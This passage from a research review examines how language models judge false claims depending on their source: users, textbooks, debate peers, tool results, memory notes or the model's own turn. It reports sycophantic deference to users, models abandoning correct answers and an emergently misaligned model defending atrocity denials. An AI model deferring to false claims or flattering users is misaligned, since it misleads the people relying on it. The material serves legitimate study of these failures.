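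The prompts cited a source with a phrase such as "as shown in my textbook" but did not include the source's text. The experiment therefore concerns errors that users report from a source, which may differ from errors in a document included in the prompt. A user can misread a textbook, so a model might reject the user's report without rejecting the textbook. If the prompt included the page itself, the model could not attribute the error to a misreading, but it might also detect that the false statement conflicts with the rest of the page.

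Across all seven models, 65.3 percent of replies to the student and the professor contained some objection to the false statement. The models objected less to a textbook's claims than to a friend's, and they tended to object less directly the more authority the source had. Trusting a textbook over a friend is reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer, but harder to justify when it would recognise the claim as false if asked.

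A reply can also object to a false statement without correcting the user. Of all the replies to the student and the professor, 29.4 percent mixed objections with praise or agreement, as did 60.1 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The researchers then showed some of the replies to 300 people. English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate in 28.7 percent of cases after reading only an indirect objection, and in 46.7 percent after reading an explicit statement that it was wrong.

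### A bare statement and something a speaker said

Attributing a claim to an anonymous speaker can change a model's verdict on it, even if the speaker has no authority. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DialDefer* by giving four models 3,244 items, each with one right and one wrong answer. In the first version, the model read a statement that the correct answer to a question was X, and judged whether the statement was correct. In the second, "Speaker 1" asked the question, "Speaker 2" answered X, and the model judged whether Speaker 2 was correct.

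Rabbani and colleagues call the resulting shift towards agreement dialogic deference. Their score is

(change in accuracy on right answers) − (change in accuracy on wrong answers),

where each change is the accuracy with a speaker minus the accuracy with a bare statement. A positive score means that the model agrees more when a speaker gives the answer, and a negative score means that it agrees less.

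Overall accuracy can hide a model's deference to a speaker. When a speaker gave the answer, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 69.1 percent of right answers, up from 53.3 percent, but rejected only 49.4 percent of wrong ones, down from 67.4 percent. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Its deference score was 15.8 + 18.0 = 33.8, which means it judged answers correct about 17 points more often.

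| Model | All items | Graduate-level science | Competition mathematics | Disputes from Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | −53.0 | −46.7 | +57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | +9.0 | −3.0 | −4.3 | +31.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +29.5 | +26.9 | +36.0 | +87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +33.8 | +32.8 | +25.3 | +68.6 |

GPT-4o's overall score is near zero because large effects in opposite directions nearly cancel out. On the science questions, it accepted 70.9 percent of right answers when they were stated without a speaker but only 41.8 percent when they were attributed to one. GPT-4o mini was also stricter with attributed claims on medical exam questions, where it scored −22.9. Attributing a claim to a speaker therefore doesn't always make a model more likely to accept it, although these four models are old and newer ones may behave differently.

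The Reddit disputes come from a forum where people post conversations and ask whether they are overreacting. Rabbani and colleagues wrote a verdict on the other person in each of 280 disputes and presented it either as a bare statement or as the poster's opinion. All four models agreed with the verdict much more when the poster gave it. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that the other person judged the poster, the scores fell to between −57 and −69.

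Both verdicts came from people in the dispute, but naming one person raised agreement and naming the other lowered it. Rabbani and colleagues attribute this difference to the background story, which the poster wrote and which favours the poster. This suggests that a third party with a stake in the argument is a poor substitute for a neutral one.

Labelling the speaker as a human or an LLM also made a difference. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini scored 28.0 with the plain speaker labels, where a positive score means deference. The score rose by 1.5 points when Speaker 2 became "User" and fell by 16.2 when Speaker 2 became "LLM". The fall leaves a score of 11.8, so the model had become less deferential but not sceptical, although Rabbani and colleagues describe the change as a swing from deference to scepticism. Their main results give 16.8 for the same model and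 questions, which would put the "LLM" score at about zero. Names that suggested a gender or an ethnicity had little effect.

Both versions use the same question and answer, but the model's task differs slightly. Calling something "the correct answer" is a stronger claim than just giving it as an answer. For example, when the question was what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, a model rejected "digging" as too simple when it was a bare statement but accepted it from Speaker 2. People also apply looser standards in conversation, so some of the deference may be a response to the wording. But that can't explain why GPT-4o was stricter with speakers on science and mathematics.

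### When a model's own answer has a rival

In these experiments, a model usually judges a single claim, but it can also choose between its own answer and someone else's. Kim and Khashabi compared presenting an opposing argument as a user's rebuttal with presenting both sides together for the model to judge. The opposing argument was the full reasoning of another model that had reached a different answer.

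Most models switched less often when they saw the answers side by side. Llama 3.3 70B's switching rate fell from 86.0 to 56.5 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 65.1 to 40.6 percent. DeepSeek-V3's fell only from 36.5 to 31.7 percent, which could be chance, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 37.6 to 46.1 percent.

The side-by-side version made the models more cautious about good and bad arguments alike. They abandoned fewer of their correct answers, but they also replaced only about 56 percent of their wrong answers with the right one, down from 66 percent. Kim and Khashabi measure the net benefit by subtracting the share of correct answers abandoned from the share of wrong answers replaced. This difference was 24.6 points side by side and 21.1 points with the rebuttal, so judgement improved much less than switching fell.

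In this comparison, the opposing argument is no longer presented as a user's objection, and the model's own answer is no longer in the assistant's turn. If the assistant label made models much more likely to keep an answer, removing it should have made them give that answer up more often, but most gave it up less often. Any such effect of the label must have been weaker than the opposite effect of the user's follow-up combined with the request to reply to it.

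In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote then decides the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested what happens when a model is not told which answer is its own. They ran debates among five copies of the same model, with each copy reading one peer's answer. The standard prompt labelled one answer "your most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's, while the anonymised prompt labelled them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2".

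When the two answers differed, Choi and colleagues measured how often the model moved to its peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). The two rates need not add up to 1, because a model can also switch to a third answer. In their mathematical model of a debate,

conformity − obstinacy = [(αₚ − αₛ) + (wₚ − wₛ)] ÷ A,

where αₚ and αₛ are the model's prior belief in the peer's answer and its own, wₚ and wₛ are the extra weight it gives each answer because of its source, and A is the total weight across all answers. Without names, the model has no basis for weighting the sources differently, so the second bracket disappears. The first should average out to zero, because both answers come from copies of the same model. Subtracting the anonymous gap from the named one therefore gives the effect of the names. Choi and colleagues call this the identity bias coefficient,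 and a positive value means that the names push the model towards its peer.

On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80.0 percent of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2 percent. Without names, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 percent. The gap between the two rates fell from 0.608 to 0.024, and the coefficient is the size of that drop, 0.584. Across five models and four sets of questions, 18 of the 20 coefficients were positive. Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B, at −0.145 on school mathematics and −0.015 on the medical questions.

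In one debate, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B correctly attributed a baby's persistent diarrhoea to a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. After reading its peer's answer, it argued for the same diagnosis again, but then chose the peer's wrong option because of the peer's opinion. With the names removed, it kept the right answer. On the medical questions, removing the names made Qwen2.5-32B 64.3 percent less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 14.9 percent less likely to accept a peer's right answer.

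This result counts against the view that models protect their own answers, because telling models which answer was theirs mostly made them less likely to keep it. Predictability doesn't explain the result either, since the same model wrote both answers and neither should have been more familiar in style.

The prompts differed in more than the names. The standard prompt always put the peer's answer last, while the anonymised one shuffled the order. Pan and colleagues found that most models favour the later claim, which would make the names look more influential than they are. Both prompts ended by asking the model to consider "these agents' opinions" and update its response. In the standard prompt, that phrase follows a heading about other agents' opinions, so it seems to refer mainly to the peer's answer, whereas in the anonymised prompt it covers both answers. A cleaner test would swap the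 names instead of removing them, and keep the order and instruction the same.

There is also reason to be cautious about the smaller coefficients. The anonymous gap should be close to zero, but it was −0.157 for Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions and for Mistral-7B on school mathematics. About half of Llama's 0.307 coefficient on the medical questions comes from that negative gap.

### How far the three-way comparison has gone

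A complete test would put the same false claim in the assistant's turn, put it in the user's message, and attribute it to a neutral third party. The studies differ in how consistently they word the claim and in whether the assistant ever makes it.

| Study | Sources compared | Is the claim's wording fixed? | Does the claim appear under the assistant label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* | User, neutral third party, credible source, tool | Yes | No |
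| *Pushback in a Haystack* | Textbook, teacher, friend and others, all reported by the user | Yes | No |
| Rabbani and colleagues | Bare statement, speaker | Yes, but the question about it changes | No |
| Kim and Khashabi | User's rebuttal, side-by-side argument | Yes | No, though the model's own answer does in the rebuttal version |
| Choi and colleagues | Model itself, peer, unnamed agent | Yes, in their published examples | No, the prompt quotes the model's own answer |

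Chen and colleagues include the model's own side, since they take a false claim from its reasoning and repeat it unchanged under user, tool and memory labels. But a calculator or a stored memory is not a neutral third party. Wang and Koch compared positions attributed to the model itself, the user and another AI, but they did this by changing what the user said about a position's origin, and they used moral dilemmas, which have no false answer to correct.

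The missing experiment would use the train example to compare the assistant's finished message, the user's statement and the website quotation, each followed by the same request for the average speed. The quotation should come from a source with no special reputation, because an expert or a calculator would add authority that the other two speakers lack. Existing studies provide evidence that a user's unsupported claim has more influence than a stranger's, but they don't establish whether a false claim from the assistant would have more or less influence than the stranger's. That comparison would show whether the assistant label adds to the influence of the text itself.

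## Whether the label, the turn boundary or the surrounding words carry the effect

When a model catches an error under one label and misses it under another, the label might not be the cause. Moving a claim to a different role usually also puts it in a separate message and changes the words around it. Chen and colleagues' experiments from June 2026 come closest to separating these factors. They conclude that models fail to correct their own reasoning largely because of how the chat template labels it. Their results leave little doubt that presenting a claim differently can make a model much more likely to reject it. But on the one model with a full set of controls, the role label seems to matter less than they suggest.

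### A second copy of the false step

Chen and colleagues set up models as agents that write their reasoning in a marked block within the assistant's turn. They planted a false step in that block, such as "5 × 16 = 96" (the product is 80). The user then told the model to check its reasoning, identify any result that looked wrong, and correct it before giving the final answer.

In the baseline, the false claim appeared only in the reasoning block. Four other conditions kept it there and added an identical copy just before the user's instruction. The copy appeared as a plain user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", the output of a calculator tool, or a system message that enclosed the claim in a tag reading "memory". The main score was the explicit-correction rate, the share of trials in which the model named the false claim and rejected it.

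The 12 combinations of model and task type covered arithmetic word problems, generated logic puzzles, and multiple-choice logic questions from an existing benchmark. Most combinations had 30 tasks, and Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which the model had already failed to correct the planted step. The table gives the explicit-correction rate for three of the 12.

| Model and task | Reasoning block only | Copy in a user message | Copy in a tool result | Copy in a memory note |
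|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 67% | 73% | 83% | 80% |

On arithmetic, Llama never named the error when it was only in the reasoning block, but named it in 26 of 30 tasks when the memory note repeated it. The closed models were tested on fewer than 30 tasks because of limits on free access, so their results are less precise. Claude Sonnet 4 still named the error significantly more often with the memory note. In one batch of about 18 tasks, the note raised GPT-4o's rate of naming the error from 31.6 percent to 72.2 percent.

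Qwen already named the error in two-thirds of the multiple-choice questions without a second copy, which left less room for improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the format helped, because a model can find a mistake by eliminating options. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, named the error in 76.7 percent of arithmetic trials without a second copy, and adding one didn't significantly improve that. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, named the error in all 57 of its trials, including the 12 in which the error was only in its own reasoning. Both models could criticise their own reasoning when a user asked them to, but training a model to reason doesn't guarantee this. Qwen3-30B named the error in only 53.3 percent of trials in its reasoning mode, and the memory note raised that by 30 percentage points.

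The gain was significant in 10 of the 12 combinations, counting any combination in which at least one of the four kinds of copy produced a significant gain. That rule is generous with so many comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, for example, 52 comparisons would produce two or three significant results on average by chance alone. Nine combinations still had a significant gain after Chen and colleagues corrected for this. In a version of the analysis with a thirteenth combination, 28 of the 52 individual comparisons remained significant after the strictest correction. The overall finding is therefore secure, but it doesn't mean that every label helps every model.

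### What produced the gain on Qwen

Chen and colleagues ran most of their controls with Qwen2.5-72B on the same 30 arithmetic tasks. The results are easier to judge as numbers of tasks, because some differences are only two or three tasks.

| How the false claim appears | Tasks with the error named (of 30) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning block only | 5 | 16.7% |
| Second copy, also in a reasoning block | 7 | 23.3% |
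| System message with a nonsense tag | 9 | 30.0% |
| Wrapper that names no role | 10 to 12 | 33.3–40.0% |
| User message | 13 | 43.3% |
| Tool result | 13 | 43.3% |
| System message with a "memory" tag | 21 | 70.0% |

The control for repetition and position put a second copy of the claim in a reasoning block. The result was only two tasks above the baseline, which could easily be chance. Repeating the claim near the end of the conversation was therefore not enough to produce the effect.

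Chen and colleagues attribute the 46.7-point difference between this control and the memory note to the role alone. But the placement and surrounding words changed along with the role. One copy is in a block marked as the model's thought, and the other is in a separate message under the word "memory". Any of these differences could have contributed.

A nonsense tag helps separate the effect of the system role from that of the word "memory". Chen and colleagues left the claim in a system message but replaced "memory" with "xqzy". Qwen then named the error in nine tasks, four more than at baseline and two more than when the second copy was in a reasoning block. The gain of four over baseline is not statistically significant by the usual standard, since an exact sign test would give a probability of 0.125 even if no other task's outcome changed. With the "memory" tag in the same role, Qwen named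 the error in another 12 tasks. By this measure, the system role accounts for about a quarter of the memory note's 53-point gain, and the word on the tag for the other three-quarters.

The wrappers that named no role produced at least as many corrections as the system message with the nonsense tag, and one produced more. Chen and colleagues say that a boundary around the claim helps, the system role strengthens the effect, and the word "memory" strengthens it further, but this result leaves the evidence for the system role weak. The unfamiliar tag might, however, have confused the model and hidden some benefit of the system role. A system message containing the claim and no tag would be a fairer test.

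How to interpret the wrapper result depends on where the wrappers were placed, because a wrapper that names no role takes the role of the message containing it. If they were in the assistant's turn, setting the claim apart was enough to raise the rate without a change of role. If they were in the user's message, beside the instruction to audit, the claim had already changed roles, and the result shows only that giving it a separate user message adds little. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the boundary alone, which fits the first possibility.

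The plain user message produced 13 corrections and the wrappers produced 10 to 12, so the wrappers achieved about 60 to 90 percent of its gain over the baseline. With 30 tasks, a difference of one to three corrections could be chance. For Qwen on arithmetic, the user label may therefore have added little to the effect of making the claim stand out from the rest of the reasoning.

Setting the claim apart isn't the full explanation either. The second copy in the assistant's turn had its own reasoning block, but it led to only seven corrections, three to five fewer than the wrappers. If any visible boundary were enough, the results should have been about the same. The block's label marks its contents as the model's thought, which may have made Qwen less likely to check the claim. The difference is small, but it is the best sign in these controls that the model's own label discourages correction.

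### The word on the tag

Chen and colleagues also tried several ordinary words on the tag, always in the system role and around the same claim.

| Word on the tag | Explicit-correction rate |
|---|---|
| Memory | 70.0% |
| Retrieved | 63.3% |
| Context | 53.3% |
| Reference | 53.3% |
| Note | 50.0% |
| Nonsense string | 30.0% |

Every real word scored at least 20 points higher than the nonsense string. The difference between "memory" and "retrieved" could be due to chance. Both words suggest that the claim was stored and then brought back, so Qwen may treat it as information to check instead of a step it has already completed. These conditions all have the same role label and message boundary, so the differences between them must come from the wording.

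*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) also finds that the template's tags don't reliably separate roles, and that a text's style determines the role a model assigns to it.

The memory note also changed how Qwen began its replies. With the note, Qwen usually began with "Indeed", mentioned the note and then rejected the claim. In the other conditions, it usually began with "Actually". Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 but did not find it, although relabelling made those models correct more errors too. The opening word therefore can't explain in general why relabelling works.

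The advantage of "memory" over a plain user message also varies between runs. In the main experiment, the memory note raised the rate by 53 points and the user message by 27. When Chen and colleagues ran 15 of the arithmetic tasks three times with more randomness in Qwen's choice of words, the increases were 29 and 18 points.

### Where the user label had a larger effect

Qwen's arithmetic results may not hold for other models. A plain user message raised Llama's explicit-correction rate on arithmetic by 60 points, more than twice its effect on Qwen. Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 30 to 96.7 percent. The user message had no tag, so a tag word such as "memory" can't explain these gains.

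Llama's results also show that putting a false claim in a separate message from an outside source isn't enough to make the model correct it. The user message and the calculator's output both set the claim apart late in the conversation, but Llama corrected it in 18 of 30 tasks when it came from the user and in only one when it came from the calculator. This is stronger evidence that the label has an effect than anything in the Qwen controls.

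The name "calculator" may have made the claim seem more reliable, but that can't fully explain the result, because Llama usually gave the right final answer after the calculator's output. It may have recalculated the product without pointing out the tool's error.

On the generated logic puzzles, where the model has to work out an order from a chain of comparisons without a calculator, all four kinds of copy produced significant gains for both Qwen2.5-72B and Llama. The largest gain was 93 points, for Llama, and the user message was the most effective label. The tool result also helped on these puzzles, although it did almost nothing for Llama on arithmetic. No ranking of the labels holds for every kind of claim.

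Chen and colleagues argue that the logic results rule out the simple explanation that the new label only cues the model to check. Checking a claim about the order requires several steps of reasoning, so they infer that the copy must have given the model something to reason about. But a cue could prompt a long check as easily as a short one. And because every planted claim was false, a model could have scored well by objecting to whatever the user told it, without solving the puzzle.

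The logic puzzles also lack the wrapper and nonsense-tag controls, so the 93-point gain could come mainly from the label or mainly from setting the claim apart. The same is true of Llama's and Gemma's gains from a user message on arithmetic. Running the Qwen controls on Llama would be the most useful next step, because Llama starts at zero and its gains are large enough to divide between several causes.

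### A claim the model can point to

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a model can check a claim inside its reasoning but has not learned to single it out and reject it. They call the missing property "addressability", meaning that the model can refer to the claim as a separate object. When asked to audit its reasoning, the model redoes the calculation, often correctly, but does not say which earlier step was wrong. When the same claim appears in a user message, tool output or memory note, the model can respond to it as a specific statement, which it has had plenty of practice doing.

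This explanation differs from the view that models protect their own answers, which implies that a model should become more critical when told to trust itself less. Chen and colleagues tried prompts that told the model to distrust its own reasoning but left the claim where it was, and these did not produce the gain that relabelling did. Overconfidence probably wasn't the main obstacle, although a general warning may be too vague to change a model's confidence in one particular step.

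They also compared the memory note with three published methods for getting models to correct themselves. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and then revises it. In Reflexion, as they ran it, the model reflects on its attempt and tries again, twice. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about its intermediate results, answers each one in a fresh context, and sees those answers before the final audit. The table gives the explicit-correction rates on arithmetic.

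| Model | Instruction to audit only | Memory note | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 80.0% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3% | 86.7% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.6% | 72.2% | 63.2% | 11.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 93.8% | 76.5% | 35.3% | 100% |

The memory note scored far higher than the other methods on the two open-weight models. This fits the explanation, since Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification have a model recheck its work without presenting the faulty step as a statement to answer. But much of the difference comes from the scoring. Those two methods often led to the right answer but scored badly because the model never mentioned the wrong step. GPT-4.1 fell to 35.3 percent under Chain-of-Verification for a similar reason, as the method split the response into separate questions that the judge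 didn't count as naming the error. The table therefore doesn't show that a memory note is the best way to get a correct answer.

GPT-4o is also an exception. Self-Refine doubled its rate to 63.2 percent, only about nine points below its rate with the memory note, in a batch of fewer than 20 tasks. When GPT-4o had to write a criticism first, it could apparently identify a faulty step in its own reasoning without an outside copy to refer to.

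Chen and colleagues tried five wordings of the audit instruction, and the results give the explanation mixed support. The wording that told Qwen to point out any wrong value by name raised its baseline rate but lowered its rate with the memory note. They argue that this instruction had part of the effect an outside label normally has, because it asked the model to pick out a particular value. But the explanation doesn't account for the lower rate with the memory note, since asking for errors by name doesn't make a claim in the note harder to point to.

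That explanation also doesn't easily account for why the second copy in a reasoning block had so little effect. The copy was short, recent and separate, so it should have been easy to refer to. Chen and colleagues take this result to mean that a model needs a change of role as well as something to refer to. The tags raise a similar problem, because "xqzy" marks out a claim as precisely as "memory" does. Chen and colleagues suggest that the best label is the one that best matches the kind of claim, which could explain why the memory note worked best on arithmetic and the user message on logic. But they offer no way to tell in advance which label will match, so almost any ranking would fit their explanation.

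Chen and colleagues propose a better test: mark the step in place in the model's reasoning and mention that mark in the instruction. For example, the user could ask the model to check "step 3". This would give the model a reference to the step without repeating the claim or changing its role. If correction rose to the level seen with the user message, addressability would be a good explanation. If it stayed close to the baseline, the role itself would probably matter more.

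The experiment shows that a second copy of the false step makes the model reject the claim, but not that the model has become better at finding errors in its own turn. The original false step is still in the reasoning block when the copy appears, and the judge checks only whether the model named the claim and rejected it. A reply such as "5 × 16 is 80, not 96" therefore passes whether or not the model has detected the same mistake in its own reasoning.

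### Finished and unfinished assistant messages

None of these results show how much the turn boundary matters when the error is under the assistant label. Chen and colleagues' models always replied in a new message, even in the baseline, because the instruction to audit came from the user. In Tsui's main comparison, models always continued an unfinished message when the error was in their own turn. An experiment could measure the boundary's effect by putting the same error in the assistant's turn and having the same model either continue that message or reply in a new one, with corrections scored the same way.

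Comparing the two studies can't show whether finishing the message makes correction less likely. Llama-3.3-70B reached the right answer in 27.5 percent of Tsui's school word problems when it continued an unfinished message, and it named none of the 30 errors in Chen and colleagues' finished messages. But Tsui counted right answers without asking for a check, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for a check and counted named errors, on tasks chosen because the model had failed them. Their baseline does show that a model can fail to name an error in its own turn even after the message has ended and the user has asked it to check.

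The closest existing comparison is between Khullar and colleagues' previous-turn and same-turn ratings. GPT-5 judged its own patches less accurately, and most of that loss was already present when the patch was in a finished assistant message. Rating the patch within the same response reduced accuracy only slightly further. This suggests that the turn boundary accounts for the smaller part of the effect, at least when a strong model rates its own code on request. Whether the model is in the middle of an explanation may matter more when no one has asked it for a rating.

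A turn boundary can have a large effect even when the role stays the same. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models incompatible instructions, such as two different styles for naming the fields in a file. In one experiment, the conflicting instructions were a line from the user and a saved note, both under the user label. They appeared either together in the message that set the task or in separate messages before it.

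When the two instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either one. That share fell to between 23 and 63 percent when the instructions were in separate messages. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning off, followed the first instruction 85 percent of the time in one message and 26 percent of the time in two. The words and the role stayed the same, so splitting the message was enough to reverse which instruction the model usually followed.

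Laddha and colleagues also compared a real role label with words that describe a role. They put an operator's policy first in the conversation, either in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss models) or in a user message with a line identifying it as the operator's policy. In tasks about choosing a tool or deciding where to write a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in the user message, by 6 to 49 points. As with Chen and colleagues' nonsense tag, the privileged role had less effect than its place in the template might suggest.

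These experiments used instructions, which aren't true or false, so they don't show how a turn boundary affects error correction. A model can follow the later of two instructions without judging the earlier one a mistake. A search for typical phrases found that at most 3 percent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

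## Whether failing to flag an error means building on it

A model that ignores the false duration in the train example and answers 60 km/h neither flags the error nor builds on it. Chen and colleagues' main score gives it the same mark as a model that uses the false duration and answers 64 km/h. Whether a study finds that a claim's role matters therefore depends on whether it counts failures to flag the error or answers that build on it.

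### Right answers without a correction

Chen and colleagues rescored the arithmetic trials of two large open-weight models by asking a judge only whether the response ended with the right answer.

| Where the false claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B, right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B, right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning block only | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Copy in a user message | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Copy in a user message starting with "Wait" | 80.0% | 73.3% |
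| Copy in a tool result | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| Copy in a memory note | 80.0% | 56.7% |

When the error appeared only in its own reasoning, Qwen named it in 16.7 percent of trials but answered correctly in 76.7 percent, so in at least 18 of the 30 trials it reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. Llama never named the error but answered correctly in 21 of 30 trials.

No relabelling changed final accuracy significantly for either model, but with only 30 tasks, this is weak evidence that accuracy stayed the same. For example, Llama's accuracy fell 13.3 points with the memory note, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7.

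The two scores also rank the labels differently. Llama's final answers were most accurate after the calculator's output, which it almost never corrected, and least accurate after the memory note, which it corrected most often. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that announces a replacement value sometimes gets that value wrong too and then sticks to it, whereas a model that recalculates without announcing one can still revise its answer. If so, the correction itself can create consistency pressure.

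Recalculating a wrong figure without flagging it is good enough for a user who reads only the final answer, but the wrong figure stays in the record, where other agents can use it.

### When the model takes over the false claim

Qwen's final answer was wrong in 23.3 percent of the baseline trials, so it can't have adopted the false claim more often than that. But in a separate arithmetic test by Chen and colleagues, Qwen adopted a false claim from its own reasoning 83.3 percent of the time. When the same kind of claim came from a user message, a tool or a memory note, Qwen adopted it at most 3.3 percent of the time, or in one task out of 30. It gave the false value just as often when nobody had planted it, so claims from those three sources had no visible effect.

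The choice of tasks doesn't explain why Qwen adopted its own false step so much more often in this test. Chen and colleagues chose tasks for the adoption test that the model had already solved correctly, while for the main experiment they kept tasks on which it had failed to correct the planted claim. That difference should, if anything, have produced more adoption in the main experiment.

The difference in instructions is a better explanation. The main experiment used an audit prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues describe the prompt in the adoption test as neutral. Qwen may build on its earlier steps by default but recalculate, usually without comment, when asked to check them. Giving both instructions on the same tasks would test this.

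The gap between 83.3 and 3.3 percent is large, but the figure for the model's own reasoning comes from one model and one kind of task. The conditions may also have differed in more than the label. Qwen had already solved these problems, so if its correct working was still in the conversation when the outside claim appeared, it could compare the claim with the correct value. It might have had no correct value to compare with a false step planted in its own reasoning.

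The low adoption rate for outside claims was similar for Llama and on logic puzzles, but models stop resisting these claims when instructed to trust the external source. The rate also depends on what the user says. Kim and Khashabi found that models gave up most of their correct answers when a user wrote that the answer should be something else. An arithmetic slip in the conversation is easier to check than a multiple-choice answer, and it sounds less like an order.

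### Why final answers depend on the role in Tsui's test

Tsui also scores final answers but finds that the role makes a large difference. When the error was in its own turn, Llama-3.3-70B answered 27.5 percent of the school word problems correctly, compared with 70 percent in Chen and colleagues' baseline. Both figures count correct answers to simple arithmetic problems, so the scoring can't explain the gap.

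Tsui's lower score could be due to either the missing request to check the work or the unfinished message. The planted errors also differ, since Tsui uses a whole faulty solution and Chen and colleagues use a single wrong step.

The missing request probably matters more, because adding "Wait" closed most of the gap on these problems without ending the message. Qwen's high adoption rate under a neutral prompt also suggests this.

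However, models do well in Tsui's user condition without an explicit request, perhaps because a solution posted by a user already looks like a request. If that explains the gap, an explicit request should close most of it, as it seems to have done in Chen and colleagues' trials.

To settle this, an experiment that varies the turn boundary would also have to vary whether the user asks for a check. The request would have to come before the faulty solution in every version, because a user's instruction can't go inside an unfinished assistant message.

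### Recognising an error and still following it

A model may also recognise that a piece of reasoning is bad and still follow it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model a question with a passage of reasoning and asked whether the passage was useful. They then put the same passages into the model's own unfinished reasoning and let it continue.

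Most of the models could tell when a passage was empty rambling or concerned a different question. But their accuracy fell when the same passages appeared in their own reasoning, and they often kept working on the wrong problem. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from a short irrelevant opening.

The results for wrong solutions are closer to a role-swap experiment, but harder to interpret. The models were poor at recognising these solutions as wrong, even on questions they could often solve from scratch, so they may sometimes have failed to recover because they didn't notice the error. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but accuracy stayed well below its level with no planted reasoning. Yang and colleagues also changed the task along with the passage's location, since the models judged the passage in one case and solved the problem in the other.

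Telling a model about an error doesn't test whether it can notice the error itself. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two incorrect drafts, and told them to verify each draft before writing a new solution. On competition mathematics, the drafts typically lowered the open-weight models' scores by 10 to 20 percentage points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B fell from 51.9 to 17.5 percent on ten hard problems from a 2024 contest. The strongest closed models' scores hardly changed on those problems. With one draft, GPT-5 went from 88.8 to 88.1 percent and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8 percent.

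Cheng and colleagues then rewrote the prompt, stating explicitly that the draft was wrong and warning against copying it. Accuracy still fell substantially on all but one of the benchmarks in this follow-up, and the exception mainly tests knowledge.

They measured the draft's influence with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They drew each solution as a tree of operations and compared two solutions by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Even after the warning, the models' new solutions were closer to the wrong draft than the solutions the models wrote without seeing it were.

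In trials where the models had, on their own, explicitly judged the draft to be wrong, the OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered most of their usual accuracy or exceeded it, but gpt-oss-20B remained far below its usual level. A model can therefore identify an error and still be influenced by it. The drafts were in the prompt, not the model's own turn, so the assistant label can't have caused this. The result fits the view that any earlier text influences what a model writes next.

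### Defending a claim under challenge

To defend a claim, a model has to stand by it after someone objects. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this by putting a claim in the assistant's turn and having the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge decided whether the model stood by the claim.

Most of the claims came from the worldviews of 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. Some were false claims the character would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light. Others were false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The team also tested true claims. In a companion test, the model answered a question that depended on the claim, which showed whether the model would build on it.

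They ran these tests on versions of Llama-3.3-70B that had been given different extra training. One was trained on 300 answers in the character's voice. Another was trained with Open Character Training, a more thorough method for instilling a personality. A third showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. They tested that version on other false claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

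| Extra training | Stands by the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

All three versions reasoned from false claims more often than they defended them when challenged. The two tests use different questions and judging criteria, so the size of the gap means little. But the gap suggests that whether a model drops a claim when challenged is a poor predictor of whether it will use the claim when nobody objects.

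The controls are evidence against a general tendency to defend any claim under the assistant label. The version trained on in-character answers defended 64.9 percent of true claims, but only 0.5 percent of the false ones its character would have rejected. Before any extra training, Llama almost never defended the false claims from the emergent-misalignment test. The misaligned version defended 56 percent of them and 35 percent of ordinary true claims, a reversal of the usual preference for truth. All of these claims were in the assistant's turn, so the differences must come from their content and the model's training.

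But a model can back down without correcting the error. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model playing Darwin, when challenged about the aether, admits that he is no physicist and should not have spoken so confidently, but never says that the aether doesn't exist. Models also retracted about a third of the true claims, which shows that some retractions are concessions to the user.

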